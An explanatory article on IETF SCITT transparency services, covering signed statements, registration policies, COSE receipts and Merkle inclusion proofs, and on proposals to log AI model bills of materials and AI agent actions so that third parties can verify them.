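# IETF SCITT transparency services for records of AI models and agents

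## What is a transparency service, and why propose one for AI records?

A transparency service keeps an append-only log of signed statements and returns a receipt for each statement it accepts. Anyone who holds a statement and its receipt can later check that the statement is in the log without relying on its author's word. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an architecture for such services from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It was designed for software supply chains, to record who built a program, which components it was built from, and which tests it passed. Since 2025, drafts and papers have proposed using the same architecture for records of AI models and of what AI agents do.

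An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through software tools. It might query a customer database, send an email, change a file or make a payment. An agent action is one such step that reaches outside the model, whether it succeeds, fails or is blocked. The agent operator is the organisation that deploys and directs the agent, and it often keeps the only full record of what the agent did.

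### The trouble with a log that one party keeps

Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels a passenger's booking at 14:02, and the passenger complains that nobody asked for it. The airline produces a log entry showing that the passenger requested the cancellation at 14:01. The entry may be accurate, but the airline's own staff administer the database that holds the log, and anyone with the right password could have added the entry after the complaint arrived. An outsider can't tell from the log whether someone did.

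The airline may have strict internal controls, but the passenger cannot see them, and a court can do so only with a lot of work. This also hurts an honest operator, which cannot show that its log has not been altered.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated output. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the airline had sent the passenger the hash of its log entry on the day, the passenger could later hash the entry that the airline produces and compare the two hashes. A mismatch would show that the entry had changed. A hash stored beside the entry in the airline's own database gives much weaker protection, because whoever rewrites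 the entry can rewrite the hash too. A hash also doesn't show who wrote the entry.

A digital signature identifies who made an entry. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the message to compute a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes, so the airline cannot easily disown the entry and a stranger cannot forge one in its name. But a signature does little to stop the signer from replacing an entry. The airline can write a new one today, put yesterday's time on it, sign it and throw the old one away.

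An append-only log deals with replacement and deletion. Its simplest form is a hash chain. For the nth record r(n), the log computes

h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ r(n) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each value therefore depends on every record before it. If someone alters record 40 in a log of 1,000, then h(40) changes and so does every later value up to h(1000). An outsider who had noted h(1000) beforehand, a mere 32 bytes, would catch the alteration. (SCITT services generally arrange their hashes in a tree, which keeps proofs about single records short.)

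However, if the airline is the only party that holds the chain, it can alter record 40 and recompute the 961 values from there on in well under a second. Protection comes from somebody else holding a copy of the latest value. Even then, a dishonest log keeper can maintain two versions of the log and show one to the passenger and the other to the regulator. This is called equivocation, and outsiders can detect it only if they can compare what each of them received.

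Hashes, signatures and logs provide tamper evidence, whereas passwords, permissions and write-once storage try to prevent tampering. An administrator can still delete the file, but the deletion will be detectable if someone kept an earlier value and checks against it. None of this ensures that a record is true. If the airline's software wrote "the passenger asked for this" at 14:02 and that was false, the log will preserve the false statement. But the airline has to commit to an account before it knows which one will suit it, and that seems to be most of the value in disputes about past conduct.

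### Certificate Transparency

The web has had logs of this kind for years. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed document in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any name. One careless or compromised authority can therefore issue a certificate that lets a stranger impersonate the bank, and the bank might never find out.

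Certificate Transparency addresses this with public append-only logs of certificates. The IETF published its second version as *RFC 9162 on Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an experimental specification that replaces an earlier one. According to the IETF, the logs let interested parties, especially the owners of the names in the certificates, detect a bad certificate, but do not stop an authority from issuing one. The IETF intends browsers and other clients to eventually refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log, which would leave authorities little choice about logging.

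A 2025 case illustrates how this works in practice. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) reported in *Incident Report*, posted to a public mailing list on browser security, that an authority named Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses that address for its well-known domain name lookup service. Three of the certificates were still valid. The next day, Cloudflare confirmed in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that Fina had issued twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

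The system exposed the error, but only about a year and a half after the first certificate was issued, and the company with the most at stake learned of it from other people. Public records are useful only when someone reads them. It also helped that Zhang could see the error in the record without inside knowledge, because Fina's customers were very unlikely to control Cloudflare's address.

### What SCITT adds, and who wrote it

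*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency and matches the roles in the two systems. The table simplifies this matching, and its last column shows how the proposals for AI agents would fill the same roles.

| Role in SCITT | Web certificates | Agent actions (proposed) |
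|---|---|---|
| Issuer, who signs | Certificate authority | Agent operator |
| Signed statement | Certificate | Record of one action |
| Transparency service | Certificate log | SCITT log |
| Relying party, who checks before acting or later | Browser | Customer, business partner, court or regulator |
| Auditor, who checks the whole log | Anyone | Anyone with read access |

The main change from a certificate log, which takes certificates, is that a SCITT service treats a statement's content as opaque. The issuer may even encrypt it. Each service publishes a registration policy, which sets the conditions for accepting a statement. There is no central log, and relying parties decide which services to trust. An operator could presumably run its own service, though a sceptical outsider would gain little from its receipts.

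The work began in June 2022, when Birkholz and Williams drew up a request for an IETF session, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT)* (2022). The IETF approved a working group that October, with *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust* (2022) as its charter. The charter set a target of December 2023 for submitting the architecture for approval, and the finished document appeared in June 2026. Of its five authors, Henk Birkholz works at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and Cédric Fournet at Microsoft, and Yogesh Deshpande at the chip designer Arm. The fifth, Steve Lasker, lists no employer. Contributors came from Microsoft, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and two smaller firms.

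According to the IETF's charter, a single software product contains parts from many suppliers, who describe them in different ways. Suppliers have no uniform way to publish these descriptions, nor do customers have one to check that a description is intact or when it was published. Customers also cannot reliably tell whether the signature on a package is legitimate.

In one case that Birkholz and colleagues add, a researcher finds a weakness in a component and someone else shows that attackers can exploit it. The producer first ships a version that shields the flaw from attack, then a patch, then a new release of the component. A customer who wants to know whether the product is safe today has to find all the statements about these events, put them in order and work out who had the authority to make each one. In another case, a carmaker faces the same task across several layers of suppliers,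 because it buys software from integrators who buy from others.

Signatures alone do not serve these customers well, because a signature may stop verifying once its certificate expires, even when nothing is wrong with the software. A receipt lets a customer show that the statement passed the service's checks when it was registered. The architecture is also meant to ensure that producers cannot "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later", a concern close to the passenger's complaint about the airline.

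Four documents make up the core. An RFC (Request for Comments) is a specification published by the IETF, and COSE is the IETF's compact binary format for signed and encrypted messages.

- RFC 9943, the architecture (June 2026), defines the roles, the format of a signed statement and the duties of a transparency service.
- RFC 9942, on receipts (June 2026), is the work of Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, and sets the format for a signed proof about the contents of a log.
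- RFC 9995, on the hash envelope (July 2026), comes from Steele, Lasker and Birkholz, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope*, and lets an issuer sign the hash of a document in place of the document.
- SCRAPI, the web interface (draft of 26 June 2026), by Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, specifies the web requests for submitting a statement, fetching its receipt and finding the service's public keys.

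The months given for the three RFCs are those of the published versions. Prepublication copies of RFC 9943 and RFC 9942 carry dates in March and April 2026. Slides from the working group's 24 July meeting in Vienna (IETF, 2026) date RFC 9942 to 30 June and RFC 9995 to 13 July. SCRAPI had been approved by the time of the meeting, but it was still waiting for an editor in August 2026.

Two of the charter's exclusions also matter for AI. The working group will not develop methods to stop an authenticated issuer from making false claims, and it will not define formats for the content of statements. Anyone who wants to log facts about a model or an agent therefore has to define the record elsewhere and submit it to SCITT as the content of a statement.

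### From software to models and agents

Speakers proposed both kinds of AI record at the Vienna meeting. Evangelos Haleplidis presented an "AI Model Bill of Materials" from CoEvolution, a research project with European Union funding. According to the IETF slides, this is a set of linked documents about a model, with a central document and others on topics including the model itself, its datasets, risks, assessments and defences against attack. Each document would be one SCITT statement. This is close to what the architecture already covers, because a model is a digital product with suppliers and versions, and its bill of materials resembles the component lists that software producers already publish.

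Steven Mih of Action State Group presented the Agent Action Capsule, a signed record of what an agent did. The record goes into a SCITT log so that someone who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can verify it. Mih argues in the IETF slides that SCITT can carry such records with "no architecture changes needed". This is plausible for message formats, since the service treats content as opaque. The standard's wording fits less well, because Birkholz and colleagues define a statement as information about an artifact, and an artifact as an item moving along a supply chain. A refund or a deleted file is not obviously such an item.

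Two things that make Certificate Transparency work are also weaker for agent records. A website has to show its certificate to the browser, so the browser can require proof of logging before proceeding. An agent's payment usually goes through whether or not anyone logs it, unless the other party demands a receipt first. And a stranger could see that the 1.1.1.1 certificates were wrong, but only the passenger would have reason to suspect an entry that reads "the passenger asked for this".

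The difference with the largest practical consequences is the number of records. A software release produces a few statements, perhaps a component list, some test results and an approval, and then little until the next version. The model bill of materials that Haleplidis described has eight kinds of document. But a busy agent that acts every ten seconds around the clock would generate 8,640 records a day, and a large operator may run many agents. Delay also matters. Birkholz and colleagues designed the web interface to allow for logs that may need many seconds or longer to finalise an entry. A software producer who publishes once a month will hardly notice, but an agent that had to wait for a receipt before each step could spend most of its time waiting.

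## How is a statement signed and registered?

Suppose a company operates an AI agent that receives an invoice for 480 euros, matches it to an order and pays it. The company wants a record of the payment that the supplier, an accountant or a court can check years later. Its software writes a short file with the invoice number, amount, payee and time, signs the file, and sends it to a transparency service that another firm runs. In SCITT's terms, the file is the statement and the company is its issuer.

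### The four parts of a signed statement

Birkholz and colleagues require every signed statement to be a COSE_Sign1 message, the COSE format for data with one signature. COSE builds on CBOR, a binary encoding for the same kinds of data as the text format JSON. CBOR takes less space, partly because small integers called labels can replace field names. A COSE_Sign1 message has four parts in a fixed order: protected header, unprotected header, payload and signature. For the payment, these parts might look like this:

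| Part | Field and label | Value for the payment | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected header | Algorithm (1) | ES256, a common signature algorithm | Optional |
| | Content type (3) | JSON | Expected |
| | Certificate hash, x5t (34) | Hash of the company's certificate | This, a certificate chain (33) or a key identifier (4) |
| | Issuer, iss (1, inside 15) | urn:example:operator | Yes |
| | Subject, sub (2, inside 15) | urn:example:invoice:2207 | Yes |
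| | Signing time, iat (inside 15) | 14:02 on the day of payment | Depends on the content |
| Unprotected header | Receipts (394) | Empty when the company signs | Optional |
| Payload | | The payment file | May travel separately |
| Signature | | 64 bytes | Yes |

The signature covers the protected header and the payload. If someone later changes a figure in the payload from 480 to 4,800, or puts another company's name in the issuer field, the signature no longer verifies.

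The signature does not cover the unprotected header, so the company's software can add the receipt there, under label 394, after the company signs. The receipt does not exist yet at signing, and adding it to the signed part later would break the signature. The result is a transparent statement. It is still a valid signed statement, so the company can register it again elsewhere. If the company uses two services, both receipts go into the same header.

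Anyone who handles the message can alter the unprotected header without detection. This is presumably why Birkholz and colleagues require the service to empty that header before adding the statement to the log.

Parsers reject five example figures in the published architecture, according to slides from the IETF working group's July meeting, so developers who copy them will run into errors. Some text values lack quotation marks, and some figures use the wrong word for an empty value. The figures are only illustrations, and correcting them does not change the format.

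### Issuer and key

The issuer claim, iss, identifies whoever vouches for the statement. This can be an organisation, a device, a user or another entity, so in principle either the company or its agent could be the issuer. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft that the working group has not adopted, makes the agent operator the issuer and has an independent custodian run the transparency service. Making the company the issuer seems better for a payment, since the supplier's contract is with the company. The agent can still have its own key, because one issuer may use different keys for different items. If a thief copies that key, the company can withdraw it without affecting its other agents.

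The value of iss is only a piece of text, and something has to connect it to a key. The architecture offers three fields for this:

- x5t is the hash of an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use.
- x5chain holds the certificate itself, together with the certificates that vouch for it.
- kid is a short identifier for a key, and the parties have to agree elsewhere on which key it refers to.

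A statement must include a key identifier (`kid`) if neither certificate field is in the protected header. If either field is there, the issuer (`iss`) must follow URI syntax (web addresses are one kind of URI) and be between 1 and 8,192 characters long.

Birkholz and colleagues tell the service to check every identifier in the protected header that it has on file. They give no procedure for matching the iss value to the name in a certificate. A careful service would add one to its registration policy. Otherwise, another customer of the same certificate authority might be able to sign a record with "urn:example:operator" as its issuer and get it accepted.

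### The subject groups records about one thing

The subject claim, sub, is an identifier that the issuer chooses for whatever the statement is about. It connects separate records about the same thing. Suppose the payment is entry 51,204 in the log, and three weeks later the supplier refunds 80 euros, which the company records as entry 68,377. The company may have encrypted the payloads, so nobody can rely on them to connect the two entries. But both entries have the sub "urn:example:invoice:2207" in their protected headers, where the service and any reader of the log can see it. Birkholz and colleagues advise an issuer that learns of a change to register a new statement with the same iss and sub.

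The company's choice of subject determines which questions are easy to answer later. If the subject is the invoice, an accountant can find the records of the payment, the refund and any correction. If it is the agent, an investigator can find the records of everything that agent did, which is useful if the agent turns out to be faulty but not much help to a supplier with a single invoice. Giving every record a new subject would leave nothing to connect them. A statement has exactly one `sub`, so the company has to choose, but it can put the other identifier in an additional header field or in the payload.

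The supplier could also register its own statement, "480 euros received", under the same subject, but both firms would have to use the same string. According to Birkholz and colleagues, different issuers "might agree" on a value, but the architecture has no method for doing so. *SCITT Profile for Independently Derived Subjects* (Le, 2026), another individual draft, proposes one. Each firm describes the invoice in the same structured form, encodes the description by fixed rules and takes its SHA-256 hash. Both get the same subject without needing an authority to assign names. But if one firm writes "INV-2207" in its description and the other writes "2207", their hashes won't match.

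Nobody owns a subject, so any issuer that the service accepts can register a statement about invoice 2207, and the same log can contain statements that contradict each other. A relying party therefore has to read sub together with iss and decide which issuers to believe. It also cannot assume that the statements under one subject are complete, since the company could have registered the refund under a different subject or not registered it at all.

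### The five steps of registration

The company's software now sends the signed statement to the service. Birkholz and colleagues divide what follows into five steps.

The first is client authentication. The client is whatever software submits the statement, and it need not belong to the issuer. For example, a payment platform could submit records for hundreds of companies. The service decides how the client proves its identity. SCRAPI, the draft web interface by Birkholz and colleagues, makes authentication optional, as long as a service that skips it limits the rate of requests or defends itself against flooding in some other way. Skipping authentication does not make forgery easier, because the signature, not the login, ties the record to the issuer.

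In the second step, the service verifies the signature with the company's public key and checks that the protected header contains the required fields. To decide which keys to accept, the service keeps a list of trust anchors, the authorities it trusts to identify who holds each key. A trust anchor may be a root certificate or a pointer to an identity provider that confirms users' identities when they log in. If the company signs with a certificate, the service must find a complete chain from that certificate to a root that is on its list at the time. The service may also inspect the payload, for example to reject a payment record without an amount, but it isn't required to.

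Third, the service applies its registration policy. It checks that the protected header has the attributes the policy requires, and it can take the current state of the log into account. For payment records, a policy might accept only companies on a membership list and require a signing time within the past hour. Under the policy in Emirdag's draft for agents, the service would use the log's state to check that each new record links to the previous one by its hash, that the times are in order and that no sequence number is missing.

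A policy can also be nearly empty and admit every authenticated submission. A receipt's value therefore varies greatly between services. A receipt from a permissive service shows little more than that the company signed the record and that the record is in the log.

In the fourth step, the service registers the statement by emptying the unprotected header and appending the statement to the log. In the fifth, it returns the receipt. The service may delay the receipt but never return it before registration, and it must be able to supply one for every statement it has registered. It can perform these last two steps for a batch of statements at once.

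The log lists statements in the order they were registered. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a relying party cannot assume they were signed in that order unless the registration policy guarantees it. The company could sign a payment record on Monday and submit it on Friday, after seeing how a dispute develops. The signing time in the protected header is only partial evidence, because it comes from the company's own clock. An issuer that wants stronger evidence can include a timestamp from a third party.

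Birkholz and colleagues see little harm in submitting the same statement twice, but they require a timestamp in the protected header when the meaning of the content depends on time. Payments seem to be such a case. If the log has two entries that read "480 euros paid to the supplier", the agent may have paid twice, or someone may have submitted one record twice. A signing time on each record, or better, a unique payment number, shows which happened.

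### Policies are entries in the log too

A service could apply one policy to the company's records and later claim to have applied another. To prevent this, Birkholz and colleagues require the service to register its policies and trust anchors as signed statements in its own log, where all its relying parties can read them. The service may change either at any time, but it must apply the policy most recently committed to the log to each new statement.

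Suppose entry 2 in the log is the policy, entry 3 lists the trust anchors, and entry 51,204 records the payment. At entry 60,000, the service adopts a stricter policy that requires the name of a human approver in the protected header. In 2029, an auditor checks the payment against the policy in entry 2, and it passes, although it would fail under the later policy. If the company's certificate did not lead to any root in entry 3, the auditor would find that the service had accepted a record it should have refused.

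The service must make enough information available for auditors to repeat the checks that the policy prescribed at the time of registration. At a minimum, this means the signed statements, the policy then in force and any other data needed to authenticate the statements. For example, a company may send its certificate chain in a statement's unprotected header. The service may use the chain from there, but it must empty that header before registration. It therefore has to store the chain elsewhere so that auditors can repeat the check.

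For the same reason, SCRAPI does not let a service base its decision on unauthenticated details of the web request, such as an unsigned request header. These details never enter the log, so no auditor could take them into account.

Two things limit what an auditor can check. First, Birkholz and colleagues let each service choose the form of its policy. One service might publish a program that an auditor can run over a million entries in an afternoon, while another publishes two pages of prose that a person has to interpret. Second, the log does not record refusals. The service sends an error message to the client, so if it turned away valid records from a customer it disliked, the log would contain no trace of this. The customer's only evidence would be the error message, which the service need not sign.

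A new service also faces a circular problem, since its first policy cannot pass a check against a policy already in the log. Birkholz and colleagues allow three ways to start:

- The service begins with a policy and trust anchors in its configuration.
- It accepts a first signed statement without checks, provided that the payload is a valid policy.
- Its staff set the policy through a separate management interface that authenticates them.

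They prefer methods that set and update the policy by registration alone, because an auditor can then follow the policy's history without knowing how the particular software works. They advise against a fixed configuration for any service meant to last, because the operator could never repair a faulty policy.

### Large and sensitive records

The payment file is small, but the company may want to include the scanned invoice, the order and the emails that the agent read before it paid. These could total several megabytes and include bank details and employees' names. COSE offers two ways to keep such material out of the message.

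With a detached payload, the company leaves the payload field empty and stores the file separately, but the signature still covers the full file. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the service needs access to the file to verify the signature, so detachment makes the message smaller but doesn't hide the file from the service.

The hash envelope goes further. The company hashes the file, puts the hash in the payload field and signs that. Anyone can then verify the signature without ever seeing the file. Steele and colleagues define three header fields that tell a reader how to interpret the hash:

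| Label | Content | For the payment | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 258 | Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Yes |
| 259 | Format of the original file | JSON | Optional |
| 260 | Where to find the original file | An address in the company's document store | Optional |

Any of these fields the company uses must be in the protected header, which the signature covers. The ordinary content type field, label 3, must be absent because it describes the format of the payload, which is now a hash, and a reader could easily mistake that for the format of the original file. Label 259 is optional here, but the SCITT architecture calls for a media type in every statement, so issuers who register hash envelopes with a SCITT service have good reason to include it.

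To check the payment, an accountant first verifies the signature, which shows that the company committed to a file with this hash. The accountant then gets the file from the address under label 260, or directly from the company, hashes it with the algorithm named under label 258, and compares the result with the payload. If the two match, this is the file the company committed to.

Sending the service only a hash keeps the file private, but the service then cannot enforce a rule about the amount of a payment unless the company repeats the amount in the header. If the company deletes the file, the log still proves that a file existed, but nobody can tell from the hash that it concerned a payment of 480 euros.

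Hashing the file leaves the issuer, the subject and the file's address readable, so a subject that includes the supplier's name reveals it. The contents of a short and predictable file can also be guessed. Someone who knows everything in the payment file except the amount can hash a version for every amount up to 1,000 euros and compare each hash with the registered one. An ordinary computer can make these 100,000 attempts in well under a second. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

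### The exchange over the web

SCRAPI defines these steps as ordinary web requests. It is not yet an RFC. In late November 2026, the approved draft had been in the publication queue for 147 days, according to the IETF's document tracker, and its first edit was in progress. Further changes will probably be editorial. The table shows the exchange for the payment record, including the HTTP status codes.

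| Request | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GET /.well-known/scitt-keys | 200 | Here are the service's public keys |
| POST /entries | 201 | The payment record is in the log, and here is the receipt |
| POST /entries | 202 | The service has accepted the request and will put the receipt at this address |
| POST /entries | 400 | The service refuses the record, for example under its registration policy |
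| GET /entries/{id} | 204 | Registration is still in progress |
| GET /entries/{id} | 200 | Here is the receipt |
| GET /entries/{id} | 404 | There is no receipt, possibly because registration failed |
| Any of these | 429 | This client has sent too many requests and must wait |

The first request is mainly for relying parties, but the supplier's software also fetches the service's public keys to check receipts. It must keep each key for as long as it may need to verify a receipt signed with that key. Services replace their keys from time to time, so a supplier whose receipt depends on an old key can ask for a new receipt for the same log entry, signed with a current key.

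The company's software then posts the signed statement to /entries. If the receipt is ready immediately, the service returns 201 and includes it. If the receipt will take longer, the service returns 202 with an address, which the software checks at intervals until the receipt arrives. A 202 is not evidence of registration, because the service may still fail to write the record to its log, in which case the address returns 404. A supplier who has agreed to ship goods only once the payment record is in the log should wait for the receipt.

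The HTTP code 429 means that a client has exceeded its own limit, not that the service as a whole is busy. Other codes, such as 503, indicate problems on the service's side. Each service sets its own limits, per customer or per network address. If a company's agents all submit through one account, a single busy agent could use up the allowance for the rest.

When the service returns a 429, it must state how long to wait, and the client must comply. If a response gives no waiting time, a client that retries has to wait longer after each attempt, vary the intervals at random, and give up after some number of attempts. The company therefore needs its own store for records awaiting registration, or a payment made while the service is busy could be left without a registered record. It also has to check that a receipt arrives for each record. Birkholz and colleagues argue that an attack on the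 service cannot make a registration disappear silently, but note that this holds only if clients look for their receipts.

They also consider transparency services unlikely to be in the critical path of operations where safety is at stake. An agent that must hold a receipt before it can pay would put the service in the critical path of every payment, so this assumption is worth re-examining before anyone builds such an agent.

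Software from the first half of 2026 may need changes because the service's response codes have changed. In the May draft by Birkholz and colleagues, the service answers with 303 and 302, which redirect a browser. In the June draft, it answers with 202 and 204, which a client written for the May version could easily misread. According to the IETF slides, the revision that fixed this flow also resolved three objections that had blocked approval.

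### What the service and its users must settle themselves

Two services can follow all of these rules and still be very different to use. Much of the difference comes from their policies, which can be as strict or lax as their operators choose. The rules also leave identity, storage and discovery largely open.

The SCITT architecture (Birkholz et al.) does not specify how a relying party finds the key that matches a key identifier (kid), or how an issuer revokes a stolen key. Suppose a thief uses the agent's key to sign a record of a payment that never happened. The company should announce the theft clearly, and the service can then reject further statements signed with that key. Any records the thief has already registered remain in the log, and it is up to the service and its users to agree on how to mark them.

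How statements are stored is also out of scope. To protect confidentiality, the architecture allows a service to keep only a hash of each signed statement. SCRAPI has a request for fetching a receipt but none for fetching the matching statement. The company should therefore keep its own copy of the signed payment record, because the supplier cannot learn from the receipt alone what the company signed.

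Finding relevant statements may be the largest gap for agent records. A statement's subject is meant to group it with related statements, but SCRAPI has no request that returns every statement about a given subject, such as invoice 2207. Nor does the architecture provide a way to notify the supplier when the company registers a new statement about the invoice. A supplier with read access could go through the entire log, but would more likely use a search service run alongside it, which the architecture allows. A receipt proves that each record in the search results is in the log, but not that the service returned every matching record.

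## How does a receipt prove that a record is in the log?

The supplier now holds a signed record of the 480-euro payment and the transparency service's receipt for it. The supplier can check offline that the record is in the log, using the service's public key and about a kilobyte of hashes, even if the log contains a billion other entries, most of them confidential. This works because the service arranges the hashes of its entries in a Merkle tree.

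### A tree small enough to check by hand

Suppose the log has only eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and each is just an amount in euros. The payment to the supplier is entry 5. Nobody would want to calculate SHA-256 on paper, so this example uses a toy hash function with two rules:

- To hash an entry, multiply it by 3, add 1 and keep the last two digits.
- To combine two neighbouring hashes, add 7 times the left one to 3 times the right one and keep the last two digits.

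The service hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains.

```
root                       68
                 /                  \
              91                      77
            /    \                  /    \
         05        52            46        85
        /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
hash   61   26   31   45      89   41   51   76
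entry 120   75  310   48      96  480  250   25
```

The service signs the root, 68. To show that 480 lies beneath it, the service sends the supplier three hashes, 89, 85 and 91, together with the entry's position. This is the inclusion proof. The supplier then calculates:

1. 3 × 480 + 1 = 1,441, which gives 41.
2. 7 × 89 + 3 × 41 = 746, which gives 46.
3. 7 × 46 + 3 × 85 = 577, which gives 77.
4. 7 × 91 + 3 × 77 = 868, which gives 68, the signed root.

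The position determines which side each hash goes on. Position 5 is 101 in binary. Read from right to left, each 1 puts the neighbouring hash on the left and each 0 puts it on the right.

If the company later claims that it paid 4,800 euros, step 1 gives 01 and the remaining steps give 48, so the claim fails. But the toy function, unlike SHA-256, is easy to cheat, because 580 also hashes to 41.

The supplier learns almost nothing about the other payments. It does receive the hash of entry 4, but it cannot discover the entry's contents by hashing guesses, because a real entry includes a signature that an outsider cannot predict.

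### The same tree with SHA-256

The IETF's Certificate Transparency specification defines the two kinds of hash as

leaf(d) = H( 0x00 ‖ d )

node(l, r) = H( 0x01 ‖ l ‖ r )

where d is an entry, l and r are the hashes below a node, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. Without these prefixes, someone could join the two 32-byte hashes below a node and present the result as a log entry. Its hash would equal the node's, and a proof would verify for a record that nobody had registered.

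In a SCITT log, d is the signed statement with an empty unprotected header, so the supplier's software must remove the receipt before hashing, or the leaf won't match. Developers have to agree on exactly which bytes to hash. According to slides from the July 2026 IETF meeting, one team discovered "the hard way" that a leaf was the hash of an identifier's raw bytes, not of its hexadecimal text.

The number of entries need not be a power of two. For n entries, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right branch takes the rest, divided by the same rule. An inclusion proof never needs more than ceil(log₂ n) hashes of 32 bytes each:

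| Entries in the log | Hashes at most | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 1,280 |

Some entries need fewer hashes. In an example from Steele and colleagues with 20 entries, the proof for the entry at position 17 needs three hashes instead of five, because that entry is in the small right branch, which has four entries.

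### What the receipt contains

Steele and colleagues package the proof as another COSE_Sign1 message, this time signed by the service. For the payment in the eight-entry log, it would look like this:

| Part | Field and label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Protected header | Algorithm (1) | ES256 |
| | Verifiable data structure, vds (395) | 1, the RFC 9162 tree with SHA-256 |
| | Issuer and subject (inside 15) | The service's name; invoice 2207 |
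| Unprotected header | Proofs, vdp (396) | Under −1, for inclusion: tree size 8, position 5, three hashes |
| Payload | | Empty |
| Signature | | Covers the protected header and the root |

The receipt goes into the payment statement's unprotected header under label 394. Examples in the prepublication text of RFC 9943 use the labels −111 and −222 where RFC 9942 uses 395 and 396. Software should use the RFC 9942 labels.

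To check the receipt, the supplier's software first computes a root from the payment record and the proof, as in the calculation above. It then replaces the empty payload with this root and verifies the service's signature over it.

The receipt deliberately omits the root. If the root were included, software might verify the signature over it without checking that the proof leads to the same root, and would then accept the receipt for any record. With the root detached, software has to calculate it from the record and the proof before it can verify the signature.

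The proof is in the unprotected header, where anyone can alter it. Changing a hash in the proof produces a different root, so the signature check fails. But the signature doesn't cover the tree size or the record's position. In the example from Steele and colleagues, someone could change "position 17 of 20" to "position 5 of 8" and the receipt would still verify, because in both cases the neighbouring hashes go on the left, then the right, then the left. A court that needs to know which of two agent actions came first in the log should therefore not rely on the positions in the receipts alone.

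Birkholz and colleagues also allow a relying party to verify a single receipt without checking the issuer's signature. The relying party then trusts the service to have checked that signature at registration.

Receipts also reveal how large the log was when the receipt was issued. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that stores only notices of security breaches, where each receipt discloses how many breaches came before. An agent operator with its own log would similarly tell every customer roughly how many actions its agents had taken.

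### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof concerns one state of the log. To compare two states, an auditor needs a consistency proof.

Suppose an accountant noted the root when the payment was the newest entry. The log then had six entries, and its root was 75, the last two digits of 7 × 91 + 3 × 46 = 775. Now it has eight entries and a root of 68. The service may have only added two entries, or it may also have changed an old one. To show that it only added entries, the service sends the accountant the hashes 46, 85 and 91.

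The accountant combines 91 with 46 and gets 75, the old root. Combining 46 with 85 gives 77, and combining 91 with 77 gives 68, the new root. Both results use the same 91 and 46, which together cover the first six entries, so those entries have not changed. If the service had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the hash 91 would be different, and with a proper hash function no set of hashes would lead to both roots.

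According to the IETF, a consistency proof has at most ceil(log₂ n) + 1 hashes, or 31 for a billion entries. Steele and colleagues store it under −2 in the same field, 396, along with both tree sizes. In their example, six hashes prove that a log of 104 entries extends an earlier version with 20. They tell the verifier to check the signature before this proof, but the receipt again omits the newer root, so the software must already have it. They also recommend that software return a single yes or no for both checks, since a program that receives two results might act on a valid signature even when the proof is invalid.

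Birkholz and colleagues require inclusion proofs from a SCITT service but leave consistency proofs optional, and the draft web interface defines no request for a consistency proof. An accountant may therefore have no standard way to ask a service for proof that its log has only grown.

### Why a hash chain is not enough

A plain hash chain, in which each value h(n) is a hash of the previous value and record n, is simpler to build, but its proofs are long. Suppose the supplier wants to check record 40 against the latest value, h(1000). The supplier can compute h(40) from h(39) and record 40, but h(41) also depends on record 41, and so on up the chain. To reach h(1000), the supplier needs all 960 records from 41 to 1000, which belong to other people.

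A chain built from the records' hashes would keep their contents private, but the proof would take 960 hashes, or about 31 kilobytes. A tree needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Proving the first record in a log of a billion would take 32 gigabytes with the chain and 960 bytes with the tree.

Chains still help anyone who reads all of an agent's records in order, because a missing record breaks the link to the next one. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual draft for logging the history of AI agents, therefore uses both structures. Each event contains the hash of the previous one, and the registry builds a Merkle tree over the events.

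### Two other structures for SCITT logs

RFC 9942 defines only the Certificate Transparency tree but allows other designs. The SCITT working group has adopted one, and another had been proposed for adoption as of July 2026.

The adopted design is for the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft software that runs one ledger on several machines. Each machine executes the ledger's code in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from changing the code or copying its keys. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts*, build each leaf from three parts:

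leaf = H( transaction hash ‖ H(commit evidence) ‖ H(signed statement) )

The transaction hash covers the ledger's complete internal entry, which mainly interests auditors of the system. The commit evidence prevents receipts for entries that are not yet final. Because protected memory is limited, the machines save an entry to ordinary storage before they have all agreed on it, and a crash at that moment could still remove it from the final history. The leaf therefore contains only the hash of the evidence. A receipt must include the evidence itself, which the network reveals only once the entry is final.

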